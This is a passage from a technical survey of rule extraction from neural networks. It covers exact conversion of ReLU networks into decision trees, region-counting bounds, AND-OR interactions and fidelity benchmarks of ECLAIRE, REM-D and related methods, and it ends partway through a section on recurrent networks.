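In the example, the first test is whether a + 2b ≥ 0. If it is, h₁ equals a + 2b and h₃ is off, because its sum is the negative of h₁'s. The second test, a − 2b ≥ 0, determines h₂ and h₄ in the same way. If both tests hold, k₁ has the sum 2a − 2. When that sum is negative, a is below 1 and a + 2b is below 2, so k₂ is also off and the branch ends with y = 0. Otherwise, a third test is needed: y = a + 6b − 16 if a + 2b − 6 ≥ 0, and y = −2a + 2 if not.

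The finished tree has 12 tests and 13 leaves. The seven hidden units could have 2⁷ = 128 on-off patterns, but the conversion drops each branch whose conditions contradict one another. Four of the 13 leaves hold the formula y = 0. Together they cover a rectangle, with a between −1 and 1 and b between −0.5 and 0.5, where the network is flat. This is probably the simplest fact about the network, but the tree splits it across four branches. Hanin and Rolnick make the corresponding distinction between activation regions and linear regions. Neighbouring activation regions where the network computes the same formula merge into one linear region.

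Schlüter and Nolte state a general theorem that the tree gives the same output as the network on every input. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent multivariate regression tree with a linear model at each leaf. It identifies finding and storing all the regions as the remaining challenge. For a yes-or-no classifier, each leaf must also test whether the value of its formula is positive.

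### Counting the regions of one layer

With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the second line splits two existing regions, the third splits three, and so on. Twenty lines produce 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions.

For n units and d inputs, the maximum is

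C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. With n = 20 and d = 2 it gives 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. Twenty units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable on-off patterns, so only about one in 5,000 can occur.

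This saving depends on having few inputs. The same 20 units can produce 21,700 regions with five inputs and 616,666 with ten. With 20 inputs or more, all 1,048,576 patterns can occur.

A single layer usually has the maximum number of regions. Hanin and Rolnick point out that boundaries in general position always produce exactly this number, and that randomly chosen weights almost always put them in general position. The first layer of the worked example is an exception because its four boundaries coincide in pairs. It has 4 regions, whereas four lines in general position would give 11.

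### What depth changes

A second layer can multiply the count, because the first layer may send different parts of the input space to the same activations. Montúfar and colleagues call this folding, and each further layer can fold the result again. For example, with one input x and the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 2), the first minus the second rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3, so a single later unit that switches at 0.3 has two boundaries in the original space.

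They use this construction to prove a lower bound on the maximum. If a network has L layers of n units and d inputs, and n is a multiple of d, some setting of its weights produces at least

(n/d)^(d(L − 1)) × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

linear regions. Two layers of 10 units over two inputs can therefore have at least 25 × 56 = 1,400, compared with 211 for a single layer of 20. Three layers of 10 can have 35,000, while a single layer of 30 can have only 466.

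These are the best cases that someone choosing the weights could arrange. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), also by Hanin and Rolnick, notes that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth only for very special weights and biases. It shows that, along a line through the input space, the average number of regions is only proportional to the number of units. A unit creates many regions only if it turns on and off repeatedly as the input moves. This requires steep or finely coordinated responses, which ordinary training seems unlikely to find. Montúfar and colleagues had already pointed out that a small change to the weights doesn't destroy the regions, so networks with very many regions have a nonzero probability, though they concede that it may be very small.

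The measurements support Hanin and Rolnick, whose main theorem limits the average number of activation regions per unit of volume to (TN)ᵈ/d!, where N is the number of units, d is the number of inputs (no larger than N), and T is a constant that depends on how the weights and biases are distributed. Depth doesn't appear in the formula. They trained networks of several shapes on MNIST images of handwritten digits and counted regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. The count began near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It dipped slightly during training and then recovered, and it never grew exponentially. The count was similar when they trained on corrupted or random data, where extra regions should help.

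This is reassuring about depth but much less helpful for writing out the tree. The exponent in the formula is the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image, and the experiment looked only at two-dimensional slices. With more inputs than units, the bound becomes 2ᴺ, and a single layer of 60 units in general position reaches it, with about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) even finds that shallow networks can have more regions than deep ones when there are many inputs, so using a shallow network does not prevent a huge tree.

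Most of those regions contain nothing that looks like a digit. The 60,000 training images can fall in at most 60,000 regions, so a tree restricted to the regions that contain them has a manageable number of leaves. But the restricted tree gives no output for a new image that falls in any other region, so it loses the completeness that made exact conversion attractive.

### The choice of rule language

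The minimum size of a summary also depends on what its rules may contain. In disjunctive normal form, a summary is a list of conjunctions such as "x₁ and not x₂ and x₃", and the output is 1 if any of them holds. This form is inefficient for the parity of ten bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on. A conjunction that leaves out x₇ covers two inputs that differ only in x₇. These have opposite parity, so the conjunction is wrong about one of them. The same is true for any other bit, so every conjunction must mention all ten bits and therefore covers a single input. Since 512 inputs have an odd number of bits on, the summary needs 512 conjunctions of ten conditions each.

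A network can compute the same function with ten hidden threshold units. The first comes on when at least one bit is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives these units the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and comes on if the total exceeds 0.5. If m bits are on, the first m hidden units are on, and their weights add up to 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. The network has 121 weights and biases.

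If a rule can refer to the number of bits that are on, the summary is as short as the network. With ten bits, five rules are enough, one for each odd number of on bits (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9). A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,024 leaves, while a tree that compares the sum of the bits with a threshold needs 11. A finite state machine that reads the bits in order needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far". With 20 bits, the disjunctive list grows to 524,288 conjunctions, but the counting rules double to ten and the machine still has two states.

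In any given language, most functions have no short summary, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions of ten bits alone and far fewer short expressions. The hope for symbolic summaries is that trained networks compute unusually regular functions, but the theorems on exact conversion don't address whether they do.

Trees with oblique tests are more compact than trees that test one input at a time, but they still copy each part that the network shares into every branch that uses it. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to encode an oblique decision tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share parameters. Thirty units can therefore encode more than a billion leaves. In the worked example, the test −a + 2b − 6 ≥ 0 appears three times in the tree, in different branches, and all three copies come from the single unit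 k₃.

### Whether exactness makes a network understandable

Aytekin's conclusion has some merit. The tree has perfect fidelity on all inputs, including those outside any test set. Its tests come from the network's own units, in layer order, so it tracks the network's internal on-off decisions, which a tree fitted only to outputs does not. It can also be informative for a network with two or three inputs and a handful of units. In the example, the leaves make it easy to find the flat rectangle, which is hard to see in the weights.

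For larger networks, even one branch is too long to read. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 ReLU units and one output has 643,501 weights and biases. The exact rule for a single image has one condition for each of the 1,000 hidden units, and each condition is a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels plus a constant. With the formula at the leaf, the rule contains 785,785 numbers, more than the network itself. Some conditions will follow from others and can be removed, but each one that remains is still a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels that doesn't match any concept a reader could name. Experiments are needed to determine how large a tree people can follow, but this rule is too large to serve as an explanation.

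Exact conversion into simple steps is also not enough to make a network understandable. The weights already describe the network exactly in simple steps, namely multiplication, addition and comparison with zero. Lookup tables and machine code are exact too, yet people still find some software hard to understand.

Schlüter and Nolte, who are more cautious than Aytekin, call full symbolic execution "almost always infeasible" for networks of practical interest. They propose partial trees, in which a user expands only the branches that matter for a question. An unexpanded leaf gives the exact activations up to some layer and leaves the rest of the network opaque. Fixing most inputs and varying only a few also limits the number of branches. Both approaches are exact for the part the user examines but don't describe the whole network.

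### The difficulty of finding short reasons

Someone with a long exact rule will want a shorter one. When inputs are either on or off, a sufficient condition is a set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if removing any one value breaks the guarantee. Minimal conditions are easy to find for a single threshold unit because each input contributes to the sum separately, so we can drop values one at a time and recompute the worst case.

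For a network with a hidden layer, the problem is as hard as satisfiability, the standard example of a problem with no known fast general method. A satisfiability puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₃", and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes all of them true. We can build the puzzle into a network with one threshold unit per clause. For these two clauses the units are step(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) and step(x₃ − x₁ + 0.5). The output unit comes on only if every clause unit is on. (A ReLU network can do the same, since two ReLU units can imitate each threshold unit on inputs of 0 and 1.)

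Suppose the network outputs 0 for some input, and we want a minimal sufficient condition for that output. The empty condition, which fixes no input values, is sufficient exactly when the network always outputs 0, and this happens exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Otherwise, the condition must fix at least one value. A program that quickly found minimal conditions for every network could therefore quickly decide whether any satisfiability puzzle has a solution. Even checking whether a proposed condition is sufficient is this hard, because checking the empty condition answers the same question.

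In a decision tree that tests one input at a time, it is quick to check whether a condition guarantees one output. We follow every branch compatible with the condition and see whether they all end in the same output. But the time this takes is proportional to the size of the tree, and conversion may have made the tree exponentially large, so the difficulty has moved to the conversion. This is a worst-case result, so methods may still succeed on many of the networks people actually train.

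### Guaranteed rules from validity intervals

Validity interval analysis, which Sebastian Thrun developed in the 1990s, proves individual rules without listing regions. It assigns each unit an interval that is certain to contain its activation, then passes these intervals through the network in place of exact values.

To test a rule, the method assumes that its conditions hold and its conclusion is false, then narrows the intervals in both directions. The forward pass computes the largest possible sum for a unit by taking the upper end of the interval for each input with a positive weight and the lower end for each input with a negative weight. It swaps the ends to compute the smallest sum. The backward pass uses the assumed output to rule out activations in earlier layers. If any unit's interval becomes empty, no input can meet the conditions and contradict the conclusion, so the rule is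 proven.

Suppose the worked example is a classifier that answers "yes" when y is above zero, and the proposed rule is "if a and b are both between −2 and 2, the answer is no". Then a + 2b is below 6, so h₁ is below 6 and k₂ is off. Likewise, −a + 2b is below 6, so h₄ is below 6 and k₃ is off. That leaves y = −k₁, which can't be positive, so assuming the answer is "yes" leads to a contradiction. The proof took a few sums, and the rule covers parts of eight of the tree's 13 leaves.

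The method can fail to prove a true rule. On the flat rectangle, y is exactly zero. Each first-layer sum there lies between −2 and 2, so each of the four units has the interval from 0 to 2. These intervals allow a total as high as 8, and k₁ as high as 6. But k₁ is always off in the rectangle, because h₁ and h₃ can never be on together, nor can h₂ and h₄. The intervals don't record such connections between units. Forward intervals do prove that y is zero if a is between −0.25 and 0.25 and b is between −0.125 and 0.125, a rectangle with one sixteenth of the area. Splitting the larger rectangle into smaller pieces would extend the proof to more of it, but would require more rules and more proofs.

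A failed proof therefore leaves open whether the rule holds. The intervals also tend to get looser from layer to layer, since each layer's intervals are computed from ones that were already too wide. Someone still has to propose the rules, for example by starting from one input and widening the ranges until the proof fails. But a successful proof guarantees that the rule holds, which no fidelity score can do, and the method works for sigmoid units as well as ReLU units. Schlüter and Nolte describe verification tools that combine similar bounds with symbolic execution: if the bounds show that a whole branch is safe, the tool doesn't have to search it for a counterexample.

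### AND-OR interactions

A more recent response to the size problem describes only how the output depends on combinations of input parts, rather than the network's own units. Zhang, Ren and Lou develop it in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They divide one input, such as a sentence, into n parts and mask any subset of the parts by replacing them with neutral values, which gives 2ⁿ masked versions. An AND interaction on a set of parts adds a fixed number to the output if all parts in the set are visible. An OR interaction adds a fixed number if at least one of them is visible.

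Suppose a network scores how favourable the phrase "not bad" is. The score is 0 with both words masked, 0 with only "not" visible, −2 with only "bad" visible, and 1 with both visible. An effect of −2 for "bad" and an AND effect of 3 for "not" and "bad" together reproduce all four scores. OR interactions reduce the number of effects needed when parts are interchangeable. If "great" and "superb" each raise the score by 2, and both together also raise it by 2, one OR effect of 2 replaces three AND effects, which are 2 for each word and −2 for the pair.

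The paper's matching theorem states that a suitable set of effects reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions, to within a small tolerance. This result is weak by itself because AND interactions alone can match any function exactly, even a table of random numbers. There are as many effects as masked versions, so we can set each effect to the output for its set of parts minus the effects of all smaller subsets of that set.

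The stronger claim is that only a few effects matter. Zhang, Ren and Lou divided images and prompts into ten parts and 3D shapes into nine. Ten parts allow 2,048 effects, counting both kinds, but the models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 noticeable ones. The 100 largest effects accounted for almost all the variation in output over the masked versions, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fitting procedure favours this outcome because it chooses the set of effects with the smallest total size among those that match within the tolerance, but it could not have produced a sparse match if none existed.

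Two conditions are meant to explain the sparsity. Monotonicity requires that the output, averaged over all versions with k parts visible, rises as k rises. Smoothness requires that these averages change gradually, with the change in the step from one k to the next being at most C/n for some constant C. Ten-bit parity violates both conditions. If all ten bits are on and masking turns a bit off, the average output alternates between 0 and 1 as k rises. With AND interactions alone, parity needs all 1,023 possible effects on non-empty sets.

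Given the two conditions, the number of noticeable interactions is at most M/(ηε), where ε is the tolerance, M is a number computed from the averages, and η measures how far positive and negative effects cancel out. The theory doesn't predict η. In the experiments, η was above 0.1 for 96.6% of language-model samples and 86.9% of image-network samples. If the output is scaled to about 1, ε is 0.02 and η is 0.1, the bound is 500 × M. Even if M is 1, that is nearly a quarter of the 2,048 possible interactions, so for inputs of this size the observed sparsity is much stronger than the theorem guarantees.

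The approach also has a size problem, because the number of masked versions doubles with each added part. One test started with 25 image blocks, which would have meant over 33 million versions per image, so the researchers merged the blocks into 13 parts to make the computation feasible. In the main image experiments, they varied only the ten most active blocks and left the others visible. The resulting model is short partly because the researchers had already limited which parts it could include.

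It also models a single input. To test how far interactions recur, the researchers marked the same nine facial parts in 50 photographs of people with eyeglasses. A dictionary of the 100 most frequent interactions covered, on average, 83.0% of the noticeable ones in each photograph. For nine parts of 100 motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7%. Some interactions are evidently common to a category, but recurrence among similar objects with hand-labelled parts is far from a global rule set.

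The interactions describe a network's outputs, not its pathways. Zhang, Ren and Lou state that the whole network encodes the interactions, with no particular unit responsible, and that they are not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Their proof uses only the averaged outputs and applies to any architecture, so it can't depend on which units carried the signal. For example, the two small networks from the first section detect in different ways whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but a full set of AND interactions is the same for both and so can't distinguish their hidden units. If "yes" counts as 1, the interactions are 1 for the left input, 1 for the right input and −2 for the pair.

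## Fidelity tests on classifiers of tabular data

Converting a network exactly into rules tends to make the rules too long to read, so programs for real tasks produce rules that approximate the network. Many tests of how closely these rules match the network use tabular data. Each case is a row of values, such as a patient's test results, and the network assigns it to one of a few classes.

### The standard experiment

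Researchers set part of the data aside, train a network on the rest and extract rules from the network. They then run the network and the rules on the held-out cases and report fidelity, accuracy, the number of rules, the average number of conditions per rule and the running time.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) ran a typical fidelity test in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. They divided each data set into five parts, held out a different part in each of five runs, and averaged the results. They stopped any run that took more than six hours on a laptop.

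The comparison includes two controls that don't use hidden units. C5.0, the successor to C4.5, learns a tree from the true labels, and PedC5.0 is the same program trained on the network's predictions. PedC5.0 is the more informative control for a decompositional method because it shows how much fidelity an ordinary tree learner can reach without using the network's internals.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by queries

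A tree learner picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the training cases by the answer, and repeats this on each branch. It soon runs short of cases. If each question halves the group, 1,000 cases shrink to about one per branch after ten questions.

TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's program from the 1990s, avoids this by creating artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch. The network can label any input, so the program uses it to label these. This way, the program can base every question on at least a minimum number of cases, however deep the branch.

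The program also extends the branch with the highest score first. A branch's score is the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those inputs on which it disagrees with the network. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees on 10% of them scores 0.04, so it comes before a branch that receives 5% and disagrees on 30%, which scores 0.015. This order raises fidelity quickly, which matters if the tree has a size limit.

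TREPAN's artificial inputs are also a weakness. Because TREPAN models each feature's distribution separately, it can generate inputs whose values rarely occur together. Part of the tree may then describe how the network treats cases that are unlikely to arise in practice.

### DeepRED and REM-D: working back through the layers

DeepRED (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) fits trees between neighbouring layers, starting at the output. The first trees predict the class from the activations in the last hidden layer and give rules such as "if h₁ > 0.6 and h₂ ≤ 0.3, then class A". For each condition, such as h₁ > 0.6, DeepRED then fits a tree that predicts whether it holds from the activations one layer further back, and replaces the condition with the resulting rules. It repeats this step until the rules contain only inputs.

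Each substitution multiplies the alternatives, as in the older methods, but a deep network needs one substitution for every hidden layer. If a rule has five conditions with three alternatives each, the first substitution turns it into 3⁵ = 243 rules. If each alternative contains two conditions, each new rule has ten, and a second substitution produces 243 × 3¹⁰, or about 14 million rules. Many would be redundant or contradictory, but the program has to generate them before it can delete them.

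REM-D follows the same procedure with two improvements. It uses C5.0 instead of C4.5, and it substitutes rules as soon as it extracts them, which saves memory. Its running time can still grow exponentially.

In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues tested rule extraction on breast cancer patients' records, using about 1,000 measurements of gene activity per patient. One network predicted whether a tumour was ER-positive or ER-negative, a distinction that helps determine treatment. The network was right for 95.7% of test patients. The extracted rules were right for 92.1%, and their fidelity to the network was 92.6%. The median rule set had 103 rules.

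A second network distinguished two types of tumour, defined by their appearance under the microscope. The network's accuracy was 88.2%, the rules' accuracy was 88.6% and their fidelity was 88.4%, with a median of 137 rules. Shams and colleagues conclude that the rules closely mimic the network. But according to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who used the same task, 91.3% of these patients have the same type of tumour. Always predicting that type would have been more accurate than either the network or the rules.

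The constant answer might also have had higher fidelity than the 137 rules. With only two classes, two classifiers disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The constant answer is wrong for 8.7% of patients and the network for 11.8%, so they disagree on between 3.1% and 20.5% of patients, depending on how much their errors overlap. The constant answer's fidelity is therefore between 79.5% and 96.9%, and we can't tell whether the rules did any better.

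### What ECLAIRE changed

ECLAIRE, the program that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, replaces whole rules instead of single conditions. For each hidden layer, it does the following:

1. Run the training cases through the network, and use C5.0 to learn rules that predict the network's answer from this layer's activations.
2. Take one of these rules, such as "if h₁ > 0.6 and h₂ ≤ 0.3, then class A", and mark each training case according to whether it meets all the conditions.
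3. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this mark from the network's inputs.
4. Keep the input rules that predict "conditions met", and give them the conclusion "class A".

The program pools the rules from all the hidden layers. To classify a new case, it takes a majority vote among the rules that apply, or gives a default answer if none do.

This makes the number of rules grow additively. If a layer has two rules, and step 3 finds four input rules for one and six for the other, the result is ten rules, with no combinations to write out. With C5.0 as the tree learner, running time grows at most in proportion to the number of hidden layers, the width of the widest layer and the cube of the number of training cases.

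The gain in speed makes pathways harder to follow. The network's second hidden layer works on the output of the first, but in ECLAIRE's rule set the two layers contribute separate votes, and no rule describes how one layer's activations produce the next layer's.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the programs on six tasks. XOR is artificial, and MB-ER and MB-HIST are the two breast cancer tasks. MAGIC uses simulated telescope signals, MiniBooNE uses measurements from a particle detector, and Letters involves identifying one of 26 letters from 16 measurements of its printed shape. Each cell gives the fidelity and the average number of rules. The DeepRED results are for a version that uses C5.0.

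| Task | PedC5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0%, 1 | 88.1%, 9,150 | 88.2%, 3,337 | 91.4%, 87 |
| MB-ER | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 |
| MB-HIST | 89.3%, 13 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 |
| MAGIC | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
| Letters | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

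ECLAIRE matches or exceeds the fidelity of DeepRED and REM-D on every task, usually with far fewer rules. It lacks this size advantage on MiniBooNE, because most settings of the older programs ran past the six-hour limit there. The experimenters had to restrict the trees severely to get any result, which kept those programs' rule sets small and their fidelity low.

ECLAIRE compares much less favourably with PedC5.0. On four of the six tasks, PedC5.0 comes within two percentage points of ECLAIRE's fidelity using about a tenth to a half as many rules. It is also far quicker, taking 87 seconds on MiniBooNE, compared with 49 minutes for ECLAIRE, and it has higher fidelity on Letters. Adding the raw inputs to ECLAIRE's list of layers raised its fidelity on Letters to 64.7%, but the rules' predictions still differed from the network's in more than a third of cases.

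Using the hidden units made a large difference only on XOR. Each case has ten values between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two values is above 0.5. Splitting on either value alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally common on both branches, so a tree learner has no useful first split, and PedC5.0 produced one rule with no conditions. The network had already combined the two values in its hidden units, and ECLAIRE could use those combinations, but it still produced 87 rules for a task that four rules can state exactly. The experimenters chose XOR because it is hard for tree learners, and they did not test TREPAN, so the result doesn't establish that black-box methods in general would fail.

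All these figures are probably somewhat too high. For each program, the experimenters tried several values of a parameter that controls how finely the trees can divide the data, and they reported the results for the value that did best on the test data. A fair test would have used separate data to choose the value. The comparison between programs was also uneven, because on the breast cancer tasks the experimenters tried 14 values for ECLAIRE and PedC5.0 but only three for REM-D and DeepRED.

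REM-D's rule sets also varied much more in size than ECLAIRE's. On XOR, REM-D's had a mean size of 3,337 and a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE's had a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues suspected that networks trained from different random starting weights differ in how interpretable their hidden layers are. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead blame the substitution step, because trees change a lot when the training data change a little, and multiplying alternatives magnifies those changes. Their explanation is more convincing because ECLAIRE's sizes vary so much less.

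### How errors accumulate across layers

Chaining rules layer by layer, as DeepRED and REM-D do, also lets errors accumulate. Suppose a chain covers six layers, and each layer's rules disagree with that layer on 5% of inputs when given the network's actual activations. If none of them disagree on an input, each layer's rules pass the correct values to the next, so the chain can be wrong only on inputs where at least one layer's rules disagree. By the union bound, these are at most 6 × 5% = 30% of inputs, so the chain's fidelity is at least 70%.

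The actual fidelity may be higher. If the errors were independent, about 74% of inputs would pass through all six layers without an error (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735). If all six layers had errors on the same inputs, the figure would be 95%. An error in one layer can also leave the final output unchanged if it doesn't affect a later layer's rules. But guaranteeing 95% fidelity would require the six disagreement rates to add up to no more than 5%, or an average of about 0.8% per layer.

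Error rates can add up within a layer too. If a layer has 64 units and each unit's rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least one rule could be wrong on as many as 64% of inputs. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*, points out that highly accurate rules for single units can therefore form a rule set with very low fidelity.

### Accuracy and complexity, unit by unit

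A longer rule can describe a unit more accurately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured this trade-off between length and accuracy in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. Most of their networks classified images, but their method treats each unit as a small classifier with a row of input values, so the results are relevant to the chaining problem in general.

For each unit, they first choose a cutoff that divides its activations into "on" and "off". They pick the one that gives the most information about the network's final answer. They then choose a cutoff for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, so as to give the most information about whether the unit is on. Next they sort the inputs by the size of their weights and try every M-of-N rule that uses the N heaviest, for every M and N. The program keeps the rule with the smallest value of

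error + β × complexity,

where β sets the penalty for long rules. With β at zero, only error counts.

A rule's complexity depends on its length when written out as plain conjunctions. A 3-of-6 rule becomes 20 conjunctions of three conditions each, or 60 conditions in total. For a unit with 25 inputs, the longest M-of-N rule has 67,603,900 conditions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez divide the logarithm of the rule's length by the logarithm of the maximum length, which gives 4.09 / 18.03 = 0.227 for the 3-of-6 rule.

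Odense's thesis works through one first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The unit has 25 inputs.

| Rule | Agreement with the unit | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 93.9% | 0.227 |
| 2-of-4 | 92.3% | 0.138 |
| 2-of-3 | 90.0% | 0.099 |
| 1-of-1 | 67.0% | 0 |

Rules with three conditions come within four percentage points of the agreement reached with six, while rules with one condition do much worse, so a short rule is a reasonable summary of this unit. But the best agreement the search found at any length was 93.9%, which, by the union bound, guarantees little for a chain that needs many such rules. These figures are also not held-out results, because the program chose the rules and scored them on the same 1,000 images.

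Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for the internal layers that was both accurate and reasonably short. The final layer, which converts activations into class probabilities, was far easier to describe. Rules that mentioned as few as 3 of its 128 inputs often agreed with it on more than 99% of cases. A chain of rules across layers is limited by its least accurate layer, so Odense did not try to build one and concluded that no accurate chain existed for these networks.

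That conclusion is too strong for a search confined to M-of-N rules over the most heavily weighted inputs, since another kind of rule might have done better. Odense partly checked this on small networks by comparing the search with CORELS, a slower program that finds the best possible list of rules within set limits. M-of-N rules of similar complexity were only marginally less accurate, so the poor results for internal layers probably reflect the networks more than the search. The rules for the final layer did well, but their conditions refer to hidden units, and a reader still has to find out what those units respond to.

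### Tests from 2026

Recent work has produced much shorter rule sets. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie use a black-box method to fit a decision tree to a network's answers, then remove rules that contribute little. Their first task uses the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data set, which has 30 measurements for each of 569 tumours. The tree gave 14 rules that were 89% accurate, compared with 94% for the network.

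To find which rules mattered, they deleted each rule, pair and group of three in turn, for a total of 469 experiments. Deleting the most important rule for benign tumours lowered accuracy to 36%, while deleting three other rules together raised it to 92%. They also scored each rule by its Shapley value, a game-theory measure of how much the rule adds, on average, to every possible combination of the others. Keeping only the top four rules gave 92% accuracy. On a second data set, used to predict diabetes from survey answers, the network reached 77% accuracy, the full set of 31 rules 72%, and eight selected rules 73%.

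Four rules with 92% accuracy are a good result for someone who wants to replace the network, but Alsowail and colleagues give no figure for fidelity, though they define it and list it among their measures. The accuracies set only loose limits on it. For breast cancer, the rules are wrong on 8% of cases and the network on 6%, so fidelity lies between 86% and 98%. For diabetes, the error rates are 27% and 23%, so fidelity lies between 50% and 96%. Deleting rules to raise accuracy may also have lowered fidelity, if those rules reproduced the network's mistakes.

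The 92% may also be slightly too high, because the deletion experiments and the final scores may have used the same cases. Accuracy in the deletion experiments changes in steps of about 0.006, or one case in roughly 170. That is 30% of the 569 tumours, a common size for a test set, which suggests that the deletions were tested on the same cases as the final scores. If so, the most harmful single rule reduced the number of correct answers by three.

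*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a new network that is easier to describe. The method is meant for small, low-power chips, on which rules need fewer multiplication circuits than a network does. It first trains a small network to imitate a larger one, using adjustable curves called Bernstein polynomials as the small network's activation functions. It then divides each first-layer unit's curve at fixed intervals and wherever the curve turns or changes its bend. Each piece corresponds to a range of the unit's weighted sum, and a rule combines a few such ranges, for example "if this sum is between 0.1 and 0.6 and that one is above 0.4, then gamma ray". The method keeps rules that cover many training cases and mostly pick out a single class. A small decision tree classifies new cases that match no rule.

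On MAGIC, this produced 44 rules with 84.4% accuracy, while ECLAIRE produced 396 rules with 84.6% accuracy. Each new rule is harder to read because its conditions are weighted sums of up to three inputs, but the full set is still shorter, with about 82 conditions compared with ECLAIRE's 1,500.

Gamal El-Din and colleagues report a fidelity on MAGIC of 91.8% for their *Bern2Edge* rules and 89.4% for ECLAIRE. The second figure is a mistake, because 89.4% is ECLAIRE's result for MB-HIST and its result for MAGIC is 87.4%. The correction widens the gap, but the two figures measure agreement with different networks. The *Bern2Edge* rules were compared with a small network built to suit them, and ECLAIRE's rules with a standard one. Anyone using the *Bern2Edge* rules to understand the larger network that the small one imitates would need their fidelity to that larger network, which the 91.8% doesn't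 measure.

The share of cases the rules cover, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, also matters. On a task of predicting high income from census data, the *Bern2Edge* rules covered 78% to 96% of test cases, depending on the settings. The rules were slightly more accurate on those cases than the network was on all cases, and Gamal El-Din and colleagues take this to show that the rules discriminate at least as well as the network. The comparison is uneven because cases that match no rule tend to be hard. In one test, the network was right on only about 72% of them. The rules and fallback tree together were 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the network.

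### Beyond the test set

A held-out test estimates agreement only on cases like those in the data, and even for these its precision is limited. One of the breast cancer tasks has 396 test patients in each round. If the rules matched the network on all 396, the true disagreement rate among similar patients could still be as high as about 0.8%, at 95% confidence.

The fidelity score doesn't estimate how well the rules match the network on cases unlike the data. Gamal El-Din and colleagues tried to test such cases in two ways. First, they added random noise to MAGIC inputs that the rules had covered and classified correctly. With noise of up to 10% of each input's standard deviation, fidelity fell from 98.2% to 94.7%. Second, they trained on 2018 income data from California and tested on three other states. The network's accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points, and the accuracy of the rules with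 their fallback tree fell by 5.4. The similar losses are reassuring for someone who uses the rules to make predictions, but the second test doesn't measure whether the rules still describe the network, because the rules and the network could have misclassified different people.

Fidelity also can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. On MiniBooNE, PedC5.0 matched the network on 94.1% of cases with 151 rules, and ECLAIRE matched it on 94.6% with 1,485. These rule sets can't both describe the steps the network takes, and a difference of half a percentage point is no basis for choosing between them. The experimenters did not intervene on any hidden units, so they did not test mechanistic faithfulness.

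The networks in these comparisons are also tiny by current standards. The largest that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used has about 130,000 weights and biases, and the deepest has five hidden layers. Among these networks, larger ones did not always yield larger rule sets. The network for MB-ER, one of the two largest, yielded 48 short rules with about 140 conditions, presumably because a few of the 1,000 gene measurements carry most of the information. The network for MiniBooNE has only about 17,500 weights and biases but yielded rules with about 8,600 conditions. Extracting rules from half the training data roughly halved the size of ECLAIRE's rule sets and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point, but a MiniBooNE rule set of half the size would still have more than 700 rules.

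## Tests on networks whose correct rules are known

The two rule sets for MiniBooNE in the previous section match the network about equally well. We can't tell which is closer to the truth, because nobody knows what rules the network should have learned. Other tasks have a known algorithm. For example, if a network has learned to accept exactly the strings with an even number of a's, we can compare the extracted rules with the correct ones on every possible string instead of a test sample.

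The comparison is fair only if the network has learned the task, because faithful rules would reproduce any mistakes it makes. Researchers therefore usually train the network until it makes no errors on a large set of new examples, and then extract the rules.

### Recurrent networks as state machines

Most of these tests use recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time. In the simplest kind, each symbol changes the hidden state h by the formula

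new h = tanh(U × h + V × x),

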